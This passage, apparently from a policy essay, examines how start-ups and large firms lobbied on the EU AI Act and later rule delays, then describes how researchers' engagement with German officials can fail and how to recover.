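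Industrial policy is the strongest rival explanation. A German government briefing published by FragDenStaat, a platform for freedom-of-information requests, warns that without foundation models of its own Germany would lose talent and have little control over the technology. A government that believed this might have defended Aleph Alpha even without the 12 meetings. The United States and large American companies were also pressing for lighter rules. According to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft at the same time, which makes the European lobbying hard to separate from the American.

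The two start-ups therefore probably helped to change the German and French positions, since they had exceptional access, good timing and arguments their governments adopted. It is much less certain that they decided the outcome, because the final law contains the tiers that the three governments rejected. In that respect the law is closer to a paper of 13 October 2023 in which Microsoft asked negotiators to concentrate on the most capable models.

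The same checks help with newer claims. Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl say the Digital Omnibus largely resulted from lobbying by big technology companies. According to Sifted, a group of companies asked in 2025 for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They got a delay of 12 to 16 months for the high-risk rules and none for the model rules. Late standards and missing national authorities also help to explain the delay, which helps manufacturers and other providers of high-risk systems more than developers of frontier models.

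### How engagement fails

A researcher who overstates a claim can lose an official's trust after a single meeting. The Future of Life Institute wrote in November 2023 that the three governments had proposed to exempt foundation models from regulation "entirely". Their non-paper was weak, but it included compulsory model cards and possible later penalties. A German official who had helped write it could have used that word to dismiss the institute's better arguments. An early sign of lost trust is that an official asks twice for a source or sends a note to another expert to check. The researcher should then send a written correction to everyone who received the original.

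Some exchanges between researchers and government depend on one official who likes the subject. Meyer and Neumann (2026) argue in *Der „Faktor Mensch“ im Nationalen Sicherheitsrat* that the success of Germany's National Security Council will depend largely on choosing the right people and good relations between them. If so, a researcher's influence there could disappear when one person changes jobs. A warning sign of this dependence is that nobody else in the office has written or attended a meeting for several months. The researcher can ask to include a colleague from another unit and keep a short shared record of questions and answers so that a successor can continue the exchange.

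A change of government can undo a year's work. Kira sent its proposal in March 2025, three weeks after Germany's election and seven weeks before the new government took office. The new government moved digital policy to a new ministry, so one of the four offices Kira had written to soon lost responsibility for it. Kira addressed its next paper, on computing capacity, to the new ministry, the parliamentary groups and members of the Bundestag. Before an election, officials often stop giving dates for decisions. It then makes sense to brief career civil servants and the opposition, and to remove the outgoing minister's slogans from the proposal.

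Consultation without effect is the hardest failure to notice, because officials keep inviting the researcher back. A ministry may thank a researcher for comments on three drafts and change nothing important. After the second draft, the researcher should ask which comment led to a change and why officials rejected the most important one. If nobody can answer, and no draft, budget or instruction has changed within a year, the researcher should probably turn to another office. But change can take longer than a year. In Germany, the council's decision came 15 months after Kira's proposal, so a researcher who stops the regular meetings should still send a short update when a new incident or budget round gives officials a reason to revisit the subject.
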